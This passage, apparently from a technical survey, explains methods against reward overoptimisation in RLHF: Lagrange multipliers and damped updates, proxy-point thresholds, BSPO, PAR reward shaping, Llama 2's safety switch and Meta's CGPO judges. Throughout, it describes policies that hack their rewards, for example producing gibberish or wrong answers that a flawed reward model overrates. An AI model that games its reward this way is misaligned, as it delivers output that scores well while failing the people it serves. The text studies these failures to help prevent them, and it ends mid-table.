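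This formula does not require a trained policy. Huang and colleagues collected 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from Alpaca-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and scored them for helpfulness and safety. They calculated a weight for each of eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4 and trained a model with each weight. The measured gains in safety were close to the predictions, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints.

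The method needs at least about 100 replies per prompt. With fewer, the calculated weight tended to be too high, particularly for large margins. A large margin presumably depends on unusually safe replies, which a small sample may not contain. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins.

The experiments could not reveal replies that exploit the safety model, because the scoring models used to calculate the weight also supplied the training signal and measured the safety gains. Huang and colleagues prove that a small error in the safety model leads to a correspondingly small breach of the constraint. But they measure that error on the reference model's replies, whereas overoptimisation occurs when the policy writes replies that the reference model rarely would.

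### Does the result hold for real networks?

The duality result applies when a model can produce any probability distribution over replies. A real language model can produce only the distributions its parameters allow, and averaging the parameters of two models doesn't give a mixture of their replies. The set of achievable trade-offs can therefore be non-convex again. In an extreme case, a network might be unable to randomize, so it would always give the same reply to a given prompt. A floor of 0.6 on average quality would then select B, but no weight on quality could.

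Large language models are far from that extreme. They can write C 60 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent by splitting the probability between two opening words. If a network can come close to the ideal distribution, a weight that suits that distribution should nearly suit the network. The close match between predicted and measured safety in the Alpaca experiments supports this, though only for one model, one constraint and one kind of training. Even if a network can represent the best distribution, training may fail to find it.

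Other methods find the weight during training. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first train a model on reward preferences with ordinary DPO, then use it to provide reward information while fine-tuning a second model to keep a cost below a threshold. This saves memory because it requires two trained models, while some earlier methods need three. They also prove limits on how much reward the method loses and how far it can break the constraint.

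### Letting training adjust the weight

A weight that training adjusts in response to a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier. Developers have used multipliers to train dialogue models and in Safe RLHF, a method for making chatbots both helpful and harmless. For an average quality floor, each round has three steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of replies, and a judge or reward model measures their mean quality.
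2. The algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η × (floor − mean quality)).
3. The policy takes an ordinary training step with reward + λ × quality as its score.

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier changes. With a floor of 0.6, a mean quality of 0.4 and η = 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.1. If mean quality is 0.8, it falls by 0.1, though never below zero. When η = 0, the multiplier keeps its initial value and acts as a fixed penalty. A badly chosen step size can make training slow or unstable, but it doesn't change the target. In the classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, training reached the 70 per cent target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. It missed with the five smallest, including zero, because the multiplier was still too low when training ended.

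Updating the multiplier adds little computation, because it takes only a few arithmetic operations. Ramirez and colleagues found that running time rose by 5.2 per cent for the classifier and 1.6 per cent for a network with a limit on its connections. A language-model developer also needs quality scores, but a fixed penalty on quality would require them too.

The main difficulty is oscillation. The multiplier adds up past shortfalls, so after a long period below the floor it is much too high, and it stays too high for a while after quality recovers. The policy therefore overshoots the floor. Then the multiplier falls too far, and quality drops below the floor again.

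A simplified version of the example with A and C shows how this happens. Without a KL penalty, training moves towards C when λ is above 0.7 and towards A when it is below. Suppose each policy step changes mean quality by (λ − 0.7)/2, with mean quality kept between 0 and 1. Both λ and mean quality start at 0, and η is 0.5.

| Round | Plain update: λ | Plain update: mean quality | Damped update: λ | Damped update: mean quality |
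|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

With the plain update, quality reaches the floor in round 5, but by then the multiplier is 1.29, almost twice the 0.7 at which training would hold steady. Quality climbs to its maximum and later falls to 0.19. A developer who stopped the run in round 15 would get a much worse policy than one who stopped in round 5.

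The damped update also adds to the multiplier the change in the shortfall since the previous round. Between rounds 3 and 4 the shortfall drops from 0.5 to 0.325. The plain part of the rule adds half of 0.325, about 0.16, and the damping term subtracts 0.175, so the multiplier stops rising in round 5, before quality has reached the floor. Engineers call this a proportional-integral (PI) controller because it responds in proportion to both the current error and its accumulated total.

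Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, tested a version of this on an image classifier whose layers each had to keep a density of at most 30 per cent. Plain updates made the layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points sparser than required, and test accuracy was 84.1 per cent. With damping, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy rose to 86.2 per cent. Too much damping left the network above the limit. Standard momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying part of each step over to the next, did not stop the overshooting. When applied to a multiplier, it can push the weight up most strongly just as the violation is shrinking.

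Damping is harder when the measurements are noisy. In a fairness task, Sohrabi and colleagues found that the damping term amplified random changes in the measured constraint and made the multipliers unstable. Smoothing the measurements with a moving average solved the problem. Language-model developers are likely to face similar noise, because they estimate mean quality from a limited number of replies. Even with a perfect judge, the mean of 64 replies from the mix of A, B and C that meets the floor would typically be off by 0.055.

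Damping can also let the method reach answers that plain updates miss. In the cosine example, plain updates either oscillate or get stuck at one end of the range, whereas damped updates found the right answer at all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tested. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. Damping has essentially the same effect as the augmented Lagrangian method, a 1960s technique that adds the square of the violation to the loss. With a limit of 0.6, the right answer sits at the top of an arch, and a large enough squared term turns the arch into a bowl around that point, where training can settle.

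Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien warn that this equivalence holds only when the model takes one training step for each update of the multiplier. When it takes several, they recommend adding the squared term explicitly. PPO takes several steps per batch, so a developer who updates the multiplier only once per batch can't rely on their convergence proof.

### Requirements, preferences and unnoticed changes

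The remaining objection to fixed weights is that they make developers less accountable. A developer who lowers a quality floor from 0.6 to 0.5 has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 0.74 to 0.70 looks like routine tuning, although in the three-reply example it reduces mean quality from 0.60 to 0.52. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe replies but ends up producing a few in exchange for a small gain in helpfulness. A developer who uses a weight doesn't have to state that trade, whereas a floor is a stated level that anyone can compare with the measured one.

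This is a good reason to publish a target level, but a team can do that and still train with a fixed weight. It can commit to a floor, measure the result and reject any model that falls below it. A floor can also weaken unnoticed if the team replaces the judge with a more lenient one, because the stated number stays the same.

Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements that developers handle with a fixed weighted sum. They do not object to penalties that apply only to violations. They also accept that a penalty may describe a problem better than a hard constraint when the quantity is a preference, or a proxy with no clear threshold. Many quantities in language-model training are of this kind. Few developers could say why a readability score of 0.6 is acceptable and 0.59 is not, and a hard floor at 0.6 would treat that difference as more meaningful than it is.

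They also answer several practical objections. Fixed penalties are simple and fit existing training code, but multipliers mostly fit it too. A moderately tuned penalty often works well enough, and they accept using one unless compliance is essential. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge and may need extra settings such as the damping strength. They think this calls for better constrained methods, since a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex. Finally, a model that meets a constraint in training may break it on new data. Penalties don't solve that problem either, so it is no reason to prefer them, but a floor still needs checking on prompts outside the training set.

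Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty when the quantity is a preference. When it is a requirement, the choice of method depends first on whether the problem has a structure that lets developers enforce the requirement directly, as the Salesforce researchers did when they banned repeated three-word sequences. Otherwise, it depends on scale. Smaller problems may suit classical solvers, which take fewer steps but need more computation for each one. For large neural networks, they suggest starting with a plain multiplier and adding damping if it oscillates.

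The guide does not separate requirements on an average from requirements on every reply, and the difference matters for language models. In the three-reply example, a multiplier on mean quality would settle at about 0.74 and leave a third of the replies at zero quality. A developer could instead limit the share of failing replies to zero, which would in effect be a floor on every reply. But in the exact solution with a KL penalty, any failing reply that the reference model can produce keeps some probability at every finite weight, so the multiplier would keep rising for as long as the algorithm detected failures. The duality theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it requires a policy that does better than the limit, and no policy can have a failure rate below zero. A limit of one failure in a thousand would let the multiplier settle but would allow failures at that rate.

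## Stopping where the reward stops being reliable

A quality floor requires measuring quality throughout training. If developers can measure it only a few times, they can use those measurements to find the level of proxy reward at which quality peaks, and train the policy only up to that level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested this idea with two rewards at once and called the levels proxy points. Their policy was GPT-2, which was small and dated even then, but they compared floors, caps and exact targets on the same task.

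### Finding the peak

GPT-2 generated the next utterance in everyday conversations from DailyDialog, a dataset of human dialogues, given up to five previous utterances. The first reward was METEOR, a word-overlap score that also credits synonyms and similar phrasing. The second came from a classifier that sorts utterances by intent, such as informing, asking or directing. A reply scored 1 if its intent matched that of the human's next utterance and 0 otherwise.

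Moskovitz and colleagues measured true quality approximately, with an evaluation score that was not used in the rewards. Half of the score came from three other overlap measures, including ROUGE-2, and half from three measures of how varied and how long the replies were. They first trained GPT-2 on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, with five runs for each reward. With each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then plotted the score against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the points and used its highest point to set the thresholds, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The thresholds are an estimate because none of the runs had reached that exact combination.

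They needed a surface because the best level for one reward depends on what happens to the other. Suppose m and i are the gains in METEOR and intent since the start of training, on a convenient scale, and quality is

m × (1 − m) + i × (1 − i)

Quality peaks when both gains are 0.5. If the rewards are correlated, so that training on METEOR alone also raises intent by half as much, quality in that run peaks at m = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the added intent improves quality more than the extra METEOR reduces it. If training on intent alone raises METEOR in the same way, that run also peaks at 0.6. Using these peaks as thresholds would set both too high, because a policy trained on both rewards doesn't need extra METEOR to raise its intent score. If training on one reward lowered the other, the single-reward peaks would be too low instead. In the GPT-2 experiments, thresholds from the surface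 gave better results than the peaks from the single-reward runs.

### Floors, caps and targets

| Variant | What training maximises | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the two rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared distance of each reward from its proxy point | Targets with fixed weights |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Floors |
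| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the two rewards | Caps |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exact targets |

The floors on the proxy rewards in µ-PPO limit overoptimisation because the objective is to stay close to the reference model. Once both rewards reach their floors, the policy can improve its objective only by moving back towards the reference model, so nothing pushes the rewards higher. These are not quality floors, because they apply to the same flawed scores that training exploits.

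The last three variants use Lagrange multipliers and adjust them during training. In µ-PPO, the weight on each reward stays between 0 and 1, and the weight on closeness is 2 minus the sum of the reward weights. When both rewards are far below their floors, almost all the weight goes to the rewards. In ξ-PPO, the reward weights can also become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it rises too far above its floor. This matters when rewards are correlated, because raising METEOR to its floor can also raise intent above its own floor, and µ-PPO does nothing to reverse that.

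All these thresholds constrain the average reward. The intent reward, for example, scores each reply either 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.48 means that 48 per cent of replies match the human's intent, but the threshold does not determine which ones.

In theory, an ordinary KL penalty with the right pair of fixed reward weights would produce the same policy as the exact targets, just as a fixed weight can match a floor on average quality. The advantage of thresholds is that developers can estimate good threshold levels from the evaluation scores.

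### Which variant won

The two variants that maximise closeness to the reference model, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that µ-PPO fell behind because its intent score kept rising past the threshold. The comparison was fair to plain PPO and PPO-SAT, because the researchers picked the best fixed weights for each from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

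All-PPO, the variant with caps, did worse, although it kept both rewards below their caps. The same reward counts positively in its objective and negatively in its constraint, so training raises the reward until it exceeds the cap and then lowers it again. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the worse result to this instability and show a run in which the weights swing widely, something an average over five runs can hide.

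They also moved the thresholds for ξ-PPO by 10 per cent in each direction. With lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy soon met the targets and could start moving back towards the reference model, but it levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training did little to keep the policy close to the reference model and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also gave worse results. The plots of the constrained runs cover intent scores from about 0.30 to 0.55 and METEOR scores from about 0.14 to 0.24, so a 10 per cent shift in a threshold was about a fifth of the range.

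Another test extended training to three times the original 128,000 steps, with three runs per method and the same settings. ξ-PPO remained more stable than plain PPO. That makes sense, because the best fixed weights depend partly on how long training lasts. Weights that bring the policy near the peak after 128,000 steps may carry it well past the peak after 384,000, whereas a target doesn't change with the length of the run.

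### Searching for the thresholds during one run

Finding the proxy points took ten runs before the real training could begin, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find them within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, a 1965 search procedure that needs no gradients. With two thresholds, it keeps three candidate pairs, forming a triangle on a graph of METEOR against intent. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair, and a program then computes the evaluation score at that pair. The search replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the triangle.

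For example, suppose the pairs (0.18, 0.42), (0.20, 0.44) and (0.19, 0.46) have evaluation scores of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.60. The first pair is the worst, and the midpoint of the other two is (0.195, 0.45). Reflecting the first pair through that midpoint gives (0.21, 0.48), which is the next pair to try. If the new pair is better, the search can go further in the same direction, and if it is worse, the triangle shrinks.

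The search started near the untrained policy's scores because random starting pairs led to combinations the policy couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. No pair could use more than an eighth of the training steps. The whole run reached a strong evaluation score in 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the standard procedure of ten exploratory runs and a final one.

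In one example the search settled on a pair of thresholds that was better than its neighbours but not the best on the surface. Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the range of reachable pairs was small, so the search's first triangle may have contained a good pair by luck. They did not test the search with more rewards, which would give it more thresholds to find.

### What the evaluation score leaves out

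All these methods need access to the true measure of quality, or something close to it. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that a well-funded developer could pause training from time to time and ask people to rate the output. In their experiments, a program computed the evaluation score, and they chose its six components to make overoptimisation occur, not to reflect what people prefer. They used the same score to set the thresholds and evaluate the final models. The experiments therefore show that constraints can keep a policy near the peak of a chosen measure, but they can't show that the text improved.

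The sample replies give little reason to think that it did. In one conversation, a doctor is about to examine a patient who reports a headache, a sore throat and weakness. The ξ-PPO model asked "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", which is at least sensible for a doctor. PPO-SAT's model asked for a name and then wrote "Moth" twice. In another conversation, someone has just been rejected by New York University, and the best variant replied "What did you do?" GPT-2's limits probably explain much of this, but a developer who looked only at the evaluation curves would not have known how poor the winning model's replies could be.

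### Staying near the reward model's training text

A proxy point limits the score, but a reward model may misjudge some replies at every score level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts training to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues had attributed the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike that text. The new method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), is designed to identify such replies token by token.

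Let b(token | text so far) be the probability of a token in the reward model's training data, given the text before it. If that probability is above zero, the token is supported. BSPO then changes the value of each token, meaning the reward that PPO expects by the end of the reply if the policy writes that token next:

value = the usual expected reward if b > 0, and a fixed minimum otherwise

Suppose a summary of the bridge story so far reads "The bridge is". The policy continues with "closed" 90 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.6, and with "effervescent" 10 per cent of the time, for a reward of 3.0 because the reward model overrates the strange sentence. The average is 0.84, so "effervescent" has an advantage of +2.16 and "closed" has one of −0.24. If "effervescent" is unsupported, BSPO sets its value to −15, the minimum in most of the experiments. The average falls to −0.96,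 and the advantages become −14.04 for "effervescent" and +1.56 for "closed".

The value of "closed" remains 0.6 if the rest of the reply is also supported. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages changes towards text that the reward model can score accurately. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, their updates keep improving the policy until it reaches the highest reward possible without unsupported tokens. But the theorem is about the proxy reward, so if the reward model overrates long answers made of ordinary words, BSPO will still push the policy towards them.

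### How well support predicts accuracy

To test the idea, Dai and colleagues collected replies that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training. They paired each with the starting model's reply to the same prompt and checked how often the proxy reward model and a gold model ranked the two replies in the same order. They repeated the experiment with two other random seeds.

| Run | Accuracy on supported replies | Accuracy on unsupported replies |
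|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper's main text reports the first run, which has the widest gap, but the gap is in the same direction in all three runs. The proportion of unsupported replies also grew during training.

The cause of the gap is less certain, because a reply counts as unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token. If one token in a thousand were unsupported, 5 per cent of 50-token replies and 39 per cent of 500-token replies would count as unsupported. Plain PPO's replies grew almost to the maximum length during training, so some of the lost accuracy may come from errors on long text. Dai and colleagues don't report accuracy for replies of similar length.

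Nobody knows b exactly, so the method has to estimate it. A reward model usually starts as a language model whose next-token output is replaced with a single score. Dai and colleagues keep both outputs in a network they call ScoreLM. They train it to predict people's preferences and, with a much smaller weight, the next token in the same text. Its preference predictions were about as accurate as those of ordinary reward models, and keeping the next-token output adds almost no computation.

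A language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so BSPO treats any token with a probability below 0.0001 as unsupported. Cutoffs of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked. Training improved more slowly with 0.001, which probably excluded some normal words, and with 0.0000001, which probably allowed some strange ones. The minimum value mattered less, and settings from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

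The test evaluates each token given the text before it, so it may miss repetitive loops. Once a reply has repeated a sentence several times, a language model often assigns high probability to another repetition. Each token in the loop could then pass, even though no one would write such a text. The experiments count unsupported tokens but do not examine repetition separately.

### BSPO against the other restraints

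The main experiments use the gold-model design. Dai and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on them. The policy was Alpaca-7B. With all three proxies, BSPO's proxy and gold scores rose throughout training, and BSPO reached the highest gold score. Most of the other methods showed overoptimisation.

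Dai and colleagues also tried several weights for the KL penalty. The penalised policies' gold score began to fall at a shorter distance from the starting model than any at which BSPO had problems. This suggests that a policy can safely move much further in some directions than in others, which a single limit on KL cannot reflect. The result also limits how far Gao and colleagues' comparison of KL penalties with early stopping generalises, because BSPO's policies scored better at distances where penalised policies had already declined.

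The comparison also included ensembles of four reward models. These were weak ensembles because their members differed only in the random seed, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

The rerun of ξ-PPO is especially useful because it uses a learned reward model instead of METEOR and intent. Dai and colleagues ran plain PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and used the lowest of these values as the target. ξ-PPO held the proxy reward close to the target, but the gold score kept changing and reply length varied unpredictably. Policies with the same mean proxy reward can therefore differ in quality. For example, one might write consistently decent replies while another writes poor replies and a few that the reward model hugely overrates.

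That result weakens the case for a threshold on the proxy reward but isn't conclusive. In theory, the objective of staying close to the reference model should select the least changed of the policies that hit the target, but training apparently didn't find that policy. Dai and colleagues had changed how the multiplier is updated because their runs had fewer steps, and they describe the method as unstable. They may also have spent less effort tuning it, since they were developing a competing method.

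In another test, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset instead of a gold model's labels, and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting replies. The proxy reward rose steadily for all three methods.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model, step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

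BSPO was also the only method whose win rate rose between the two checkpoints. The other two fell, but by so little that chance might explain it, and this test did not include the KL penalty or ξ-PPO. BSPO again did best in two more experiments with gold models, one with 15 per cent of the labels wrong and one with a different dataset. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested BSPO with human raters. They also note that training may include prompts unlike any in the reward model's data, for which there may be no supported reply.

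### Flattening the reward

A simpler approach leaves every reply available but reduces what the policy gains from very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a version called Preference As Reward (PAR) in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They illustrate the problem with replies from models trained with plain PPO. Asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, one model began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, described beaches and snorkelling instead.

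PAR scores the policy's reply and a reply from the reference model to the same prompt. It then replaces the reward r with

PAR reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of the reference model's reply. If there are several such replies, PAR averages the results. The formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form, so the PAR reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's reply.

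| Lead over the reference reply, in points | PAR reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |

The curve is steepest at the start of training, when the policy's replies score about the same as the reference model's. Fu and colleagues argue that a bounded reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. A curve that started slowly and levelled off abruptly gave lower win rates early in training and led to reward hacking later. They also argue that a bounded reward helps PPO's value model, which predicts poorly when rewards vary widely.

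The exact solution for a KL penalty shows the effect most clearly. Fu and colleagues mostly used a penalty weight of 0.005. Without PAR, this weight multiplies the odds of a reply with a lead of 10 points against one with a lead of 5 by exp(5/0.005), or e^1,000. Even if the first reply is gibberish that the reference model would produce once in a billion attempts, it becomes far more likely than the second. With PAR and one reference reply, the two rewards differ by only 0.0066, so the odds grow by a factor of 3.8 and the gibberish remains extremely rare. The reply with a lead of 5 still has a huge advantage over one with no lead.

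### How to choose a cap

A developer could instead use a plain reward cap, such as min(r, 5). Fu and colleagues tested several and found that lower caps reduced reward hacking. Without shaping, the win rate of Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, fell once the proxy reward passed about 6. But that threshold is specific to one reward model. In a run with Gemma2-9B, the win rate stopped improving when the reward had reached only about 3.1, and the policy collapsed soon afterwards. Since reward-model scores have no natural zero, a fixed cap can also be too high for one prompt and too low for another. PAR avoids this by measuring each score relative to the score of another reply to the same prompt.

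One method in the comparison instead sets the cap from the policy's recent rewards, clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average. As the policy learns to get higher rewards, the average rises and raises the cap, which probably explains why this method failed completely. The table gives results for Gemma2-2B after one pass through the training prompts. DeepSeek-V3 compared each model's replies with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions.

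| Method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Reply length, starting model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipping around the running average | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Averaged parameters of five reward models | 63.2% | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 70.9% | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 75.4% | 70.8% | 1.3 |

PAR beat rescaling by a moderate margin and held up better in a second pass, when the win rates of rescaling and of the averaged reward models declined. One reference reply per prompt was enough. Applying the same curve to the raw score, without subtracting a reference score, worked much worse. PAR also beat a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 at a similar level of proxy reward.

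The comparison evaluates every method after the same number of training steps, by which time plain PPO had collapsed. Someone who monitored the win rate and stopped earlier would have had a much better PPO model. Fu and colleagues describe PAR's benefit as delaying reward hacking, which gives developers more time to stop. The reward model's preference probabilities became unreliable above about 0.8. That corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over one reference reply, where PAR's curve is still almost two thirds as steep as at a lead of zero. PAR therefore continues to reward higher scores well inside the unreliable range.

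### Where PAR helped less

Results on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, depended on the model and the algorithm. With A2C, an older relative of PPO that has no clipping, Gemma2-2B's win rate eventually dropped to 0.40 without PAR but stayed near 0.74 with it. With GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell either way, from about 0.68 to 0.52 without PAR and to about 0.62 with it. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO did slightly better without PAR, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, reached about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, higher than GRPO with or without PAR.

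GRPO may benefit less from PAR because it divides each advantage by the spread of the scores in the group. If a group has two replies that lead the reference by 5 and 6 points, PAR reduces the difference between them from 1 to 0.004, but dividing by the spread restores the advantages to +1 and −1, as they would be without PAR. Unlike PAR's smooth curve, a hard cap below both scores would make them tie, so neither reply would get an advantage and GRPO would stop pushing towards the higher score. In larger groups, PAR does change the relative distances between scores, so it can still make an extreme score less dominant.

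### What developers need to know beforehand

| Method | Information needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy points | Quality measurements at many levels of each reward | Quality changes while the mean reward stays at its target |
| BSPO | The reward model's training text, and a cutoff for rare tokens | The reward model misjudges ordinary text |
| Fixed cap | The score above which this reward model is unreliable | The same score means different things for different prompts |
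| PAR | At least one reference reply per prompt, scored by the same reward model | Flawed replies score only a little above the reference |

Proxy points take the most work, because developers have to measure quality again whenever they change the reward model, but the thresholds account for any fault that the quality measure can detect, whatever its cause. BSPO and PAR need no quality measurements to run, although their developers used gold scores and judges to confirm that the methods worked. Instead, BSPO assumes that the reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, and PAR assumes that it makes them at very high scores.

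Neither assumption fits the instruction checker that accepted "China" as a chapter of alternate history. A rule checker has no training text from which to estimate support, and its scores never exceed 1, so there are no extreme scores to flatten. A proxy point could have helped only if the developers had tracked a measure sensitive to one-word replies. IFEval would not have worked, because its scores rose as the replies got shorter.

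## Pass or fail judges in Meta's multi-task training

The checker that accepted "China" was a poor reward because it was the whole reward. The same kind of program can do a smaller job: deciding whether a reply may collect a reward that comes from somewhere else. Meta used an early form of this idea for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since the two goals can conflict and might confuse a single network. During PPO, each reply received

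the safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

the helpfulness score, otherwise

Training then rescaled this number and subtracted a KL penalty.

The switch stops a high helpfulness score from offsetting a low safety score. On an untagged prompt, a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.10 receives 0.10. But an unsafe reply can still outrank a safe one, so the switch isn't quite a gate. A safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05 and ranks below the unsafe reply. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the replies the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55 per cent of the unsafe replies. The tags partly compensate for these misses, because on tagged prompts the safety score is the entire reward.

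### A separate recipe for each task

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) present Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a training method built around pass or fail tests. They object to the common practice of adding several reward models together with the same weights for every prompt. They argue that a mix of 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but can lead to risky replies to dangerous ones.

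CGPO instead sorts the prompts into tasks. The experiments use five: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, engagement (writing replies that users like) and harmful requests. Engagement and harmful requests each have their own reward model, and the other tasks share one for helpfulness. Each task also has its own judges and training settings. For example, maths and coding get a looser KL limit and more samples per prompt, because their judges are precise and finding a right answer takes exploration.

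Within each task, CGPO aims to maximise the mean reward while every reply passes all of the task's judges and the KL divergence stays below a limit. Because the judges set a floor for every reply, a Lagrange multiplier enforcing it would keep rising for as long as training detected failures. CGPO has no multiplier and uses the judges' verdicts directly.

| Judge | How it works | A reply fails if |
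|---|---|---|
| Maths | Compares the final answer with a stored one | The answer is wrong or in the wrong format |
| Coding | Runs the code on unit tests | The code fails a test, or the judge can't extract it |
| Precise instructions | Matches the text against rules such as "two paragraphs" | It breaks any rule in the prompt |
| False refusal | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to recognise refusals | It refuses |
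| Factuality | Llama 3 70B, given a stored answer | It lacks the stored fact |
| Safety | Llama Guard 2, a published safety classifier | It breaks a safety guideline |

Xu and colleagues also list a style judge but don't describe it. For each verdict from a language-model judge, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answer words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", instead of having the model write out an answer. This removes the randomness of sampling.

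Two examples from the paper show why the reward model needs such help. One prompt asked for a product of fractions, which is −15. The reward model gave 4.75 to a reply that ended with 15 and 4.59 to one that ended with −15. Another prompt asked for a function that recognises perfect cubes. A reply that listed numbers by hand, some of them not cubes, scored 1.8, while a short function that Xu and colleagues label as high quality scored 0.96. The short function is also wrong, because it uses a square root instead of a cube root and so rejects 27. A reader can easily miss this error, but a unit test that includes 27 would catch it.

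### From verdicts to updates

CGPO first converts the raw reward with the formula that PAR later used, except that the baseline reply can also come from the training data. Xu and colleagues then offer three ways to combine the converted reward with the judges' verdicts. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem.

| Reply | Verdict | Reward | Advantage with no judge | Advantage in CRPG | Role in CODPO | Role in CRRAFT |
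|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: polished but wrong | Fail | 0.88 | +0.29 | −0.31 | None | None |
| Q: right and well explained | Pass | 0.73 | +0.14 | +0.42 | Preferred | Imitated |
| R: right but terse | Pass | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.19 | None | None |
| S: muddled and wrong | Fail | 0.27 | −0.33 | −0.31 | Rejected | None |

Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) sets the reward of failing replies to zero and subtracts the average reward over the batch, which here is just these four replies. It also shrinks the reward of a reply that has become much more probable than it was under the reference model. If the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one is half the KL limit, the reply keeps half its reward. At the limit, its reward is zero, the same as for a failing reply.

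Constrained Online DPO (CODPO) trains the policy to prefer the highest-scoring reply that passes to the lowest-scoring one that fails. In the example, it pairs Q with S and ignores P, although P is the wrong answer that the reward model overrates most. Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) discards every reply that fails or has drifted too far, then trains the policy to imitate the best remaining reply, with a weight equal to that reply's reward.

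Finally, CGPO adds up the updates from all tasks, using a fixed weight for each task, so penalty weights remain. A charming reply can't make up for a failed safety test, but a larger weight on the engagement task can still pull the shared parameters away from where the safety updates would move them.

A reward of zero for failures also doesn't guarantee that every reply passes. Suppose a cautious style always passes and earns 0.5, while a more ambitious style passes 70 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 when it does. The ambitious style averages 0.56, so a policy that can only choose between the two will choose it and fail 30 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG's failure rate shrinks towards zero, but the proof assumes that the best policy under this reward never fails. Models can't achieve that on difficult maths. Their best model still got about half the problems wrong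 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

### Benchmark scores

All runs began with the pretrained Llama 3 70B model. The PPO and CGPO runs went through supervised fine-tuning, a "warm-up" of 3,000 steps of DPO, and then 600 steps of either PPO or CGPO. PPO used no judges and a single reward model trained on all the preference data. A separate baseline continued DPO to 14,000 steps. The scores are percentages.

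| Benchmark | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
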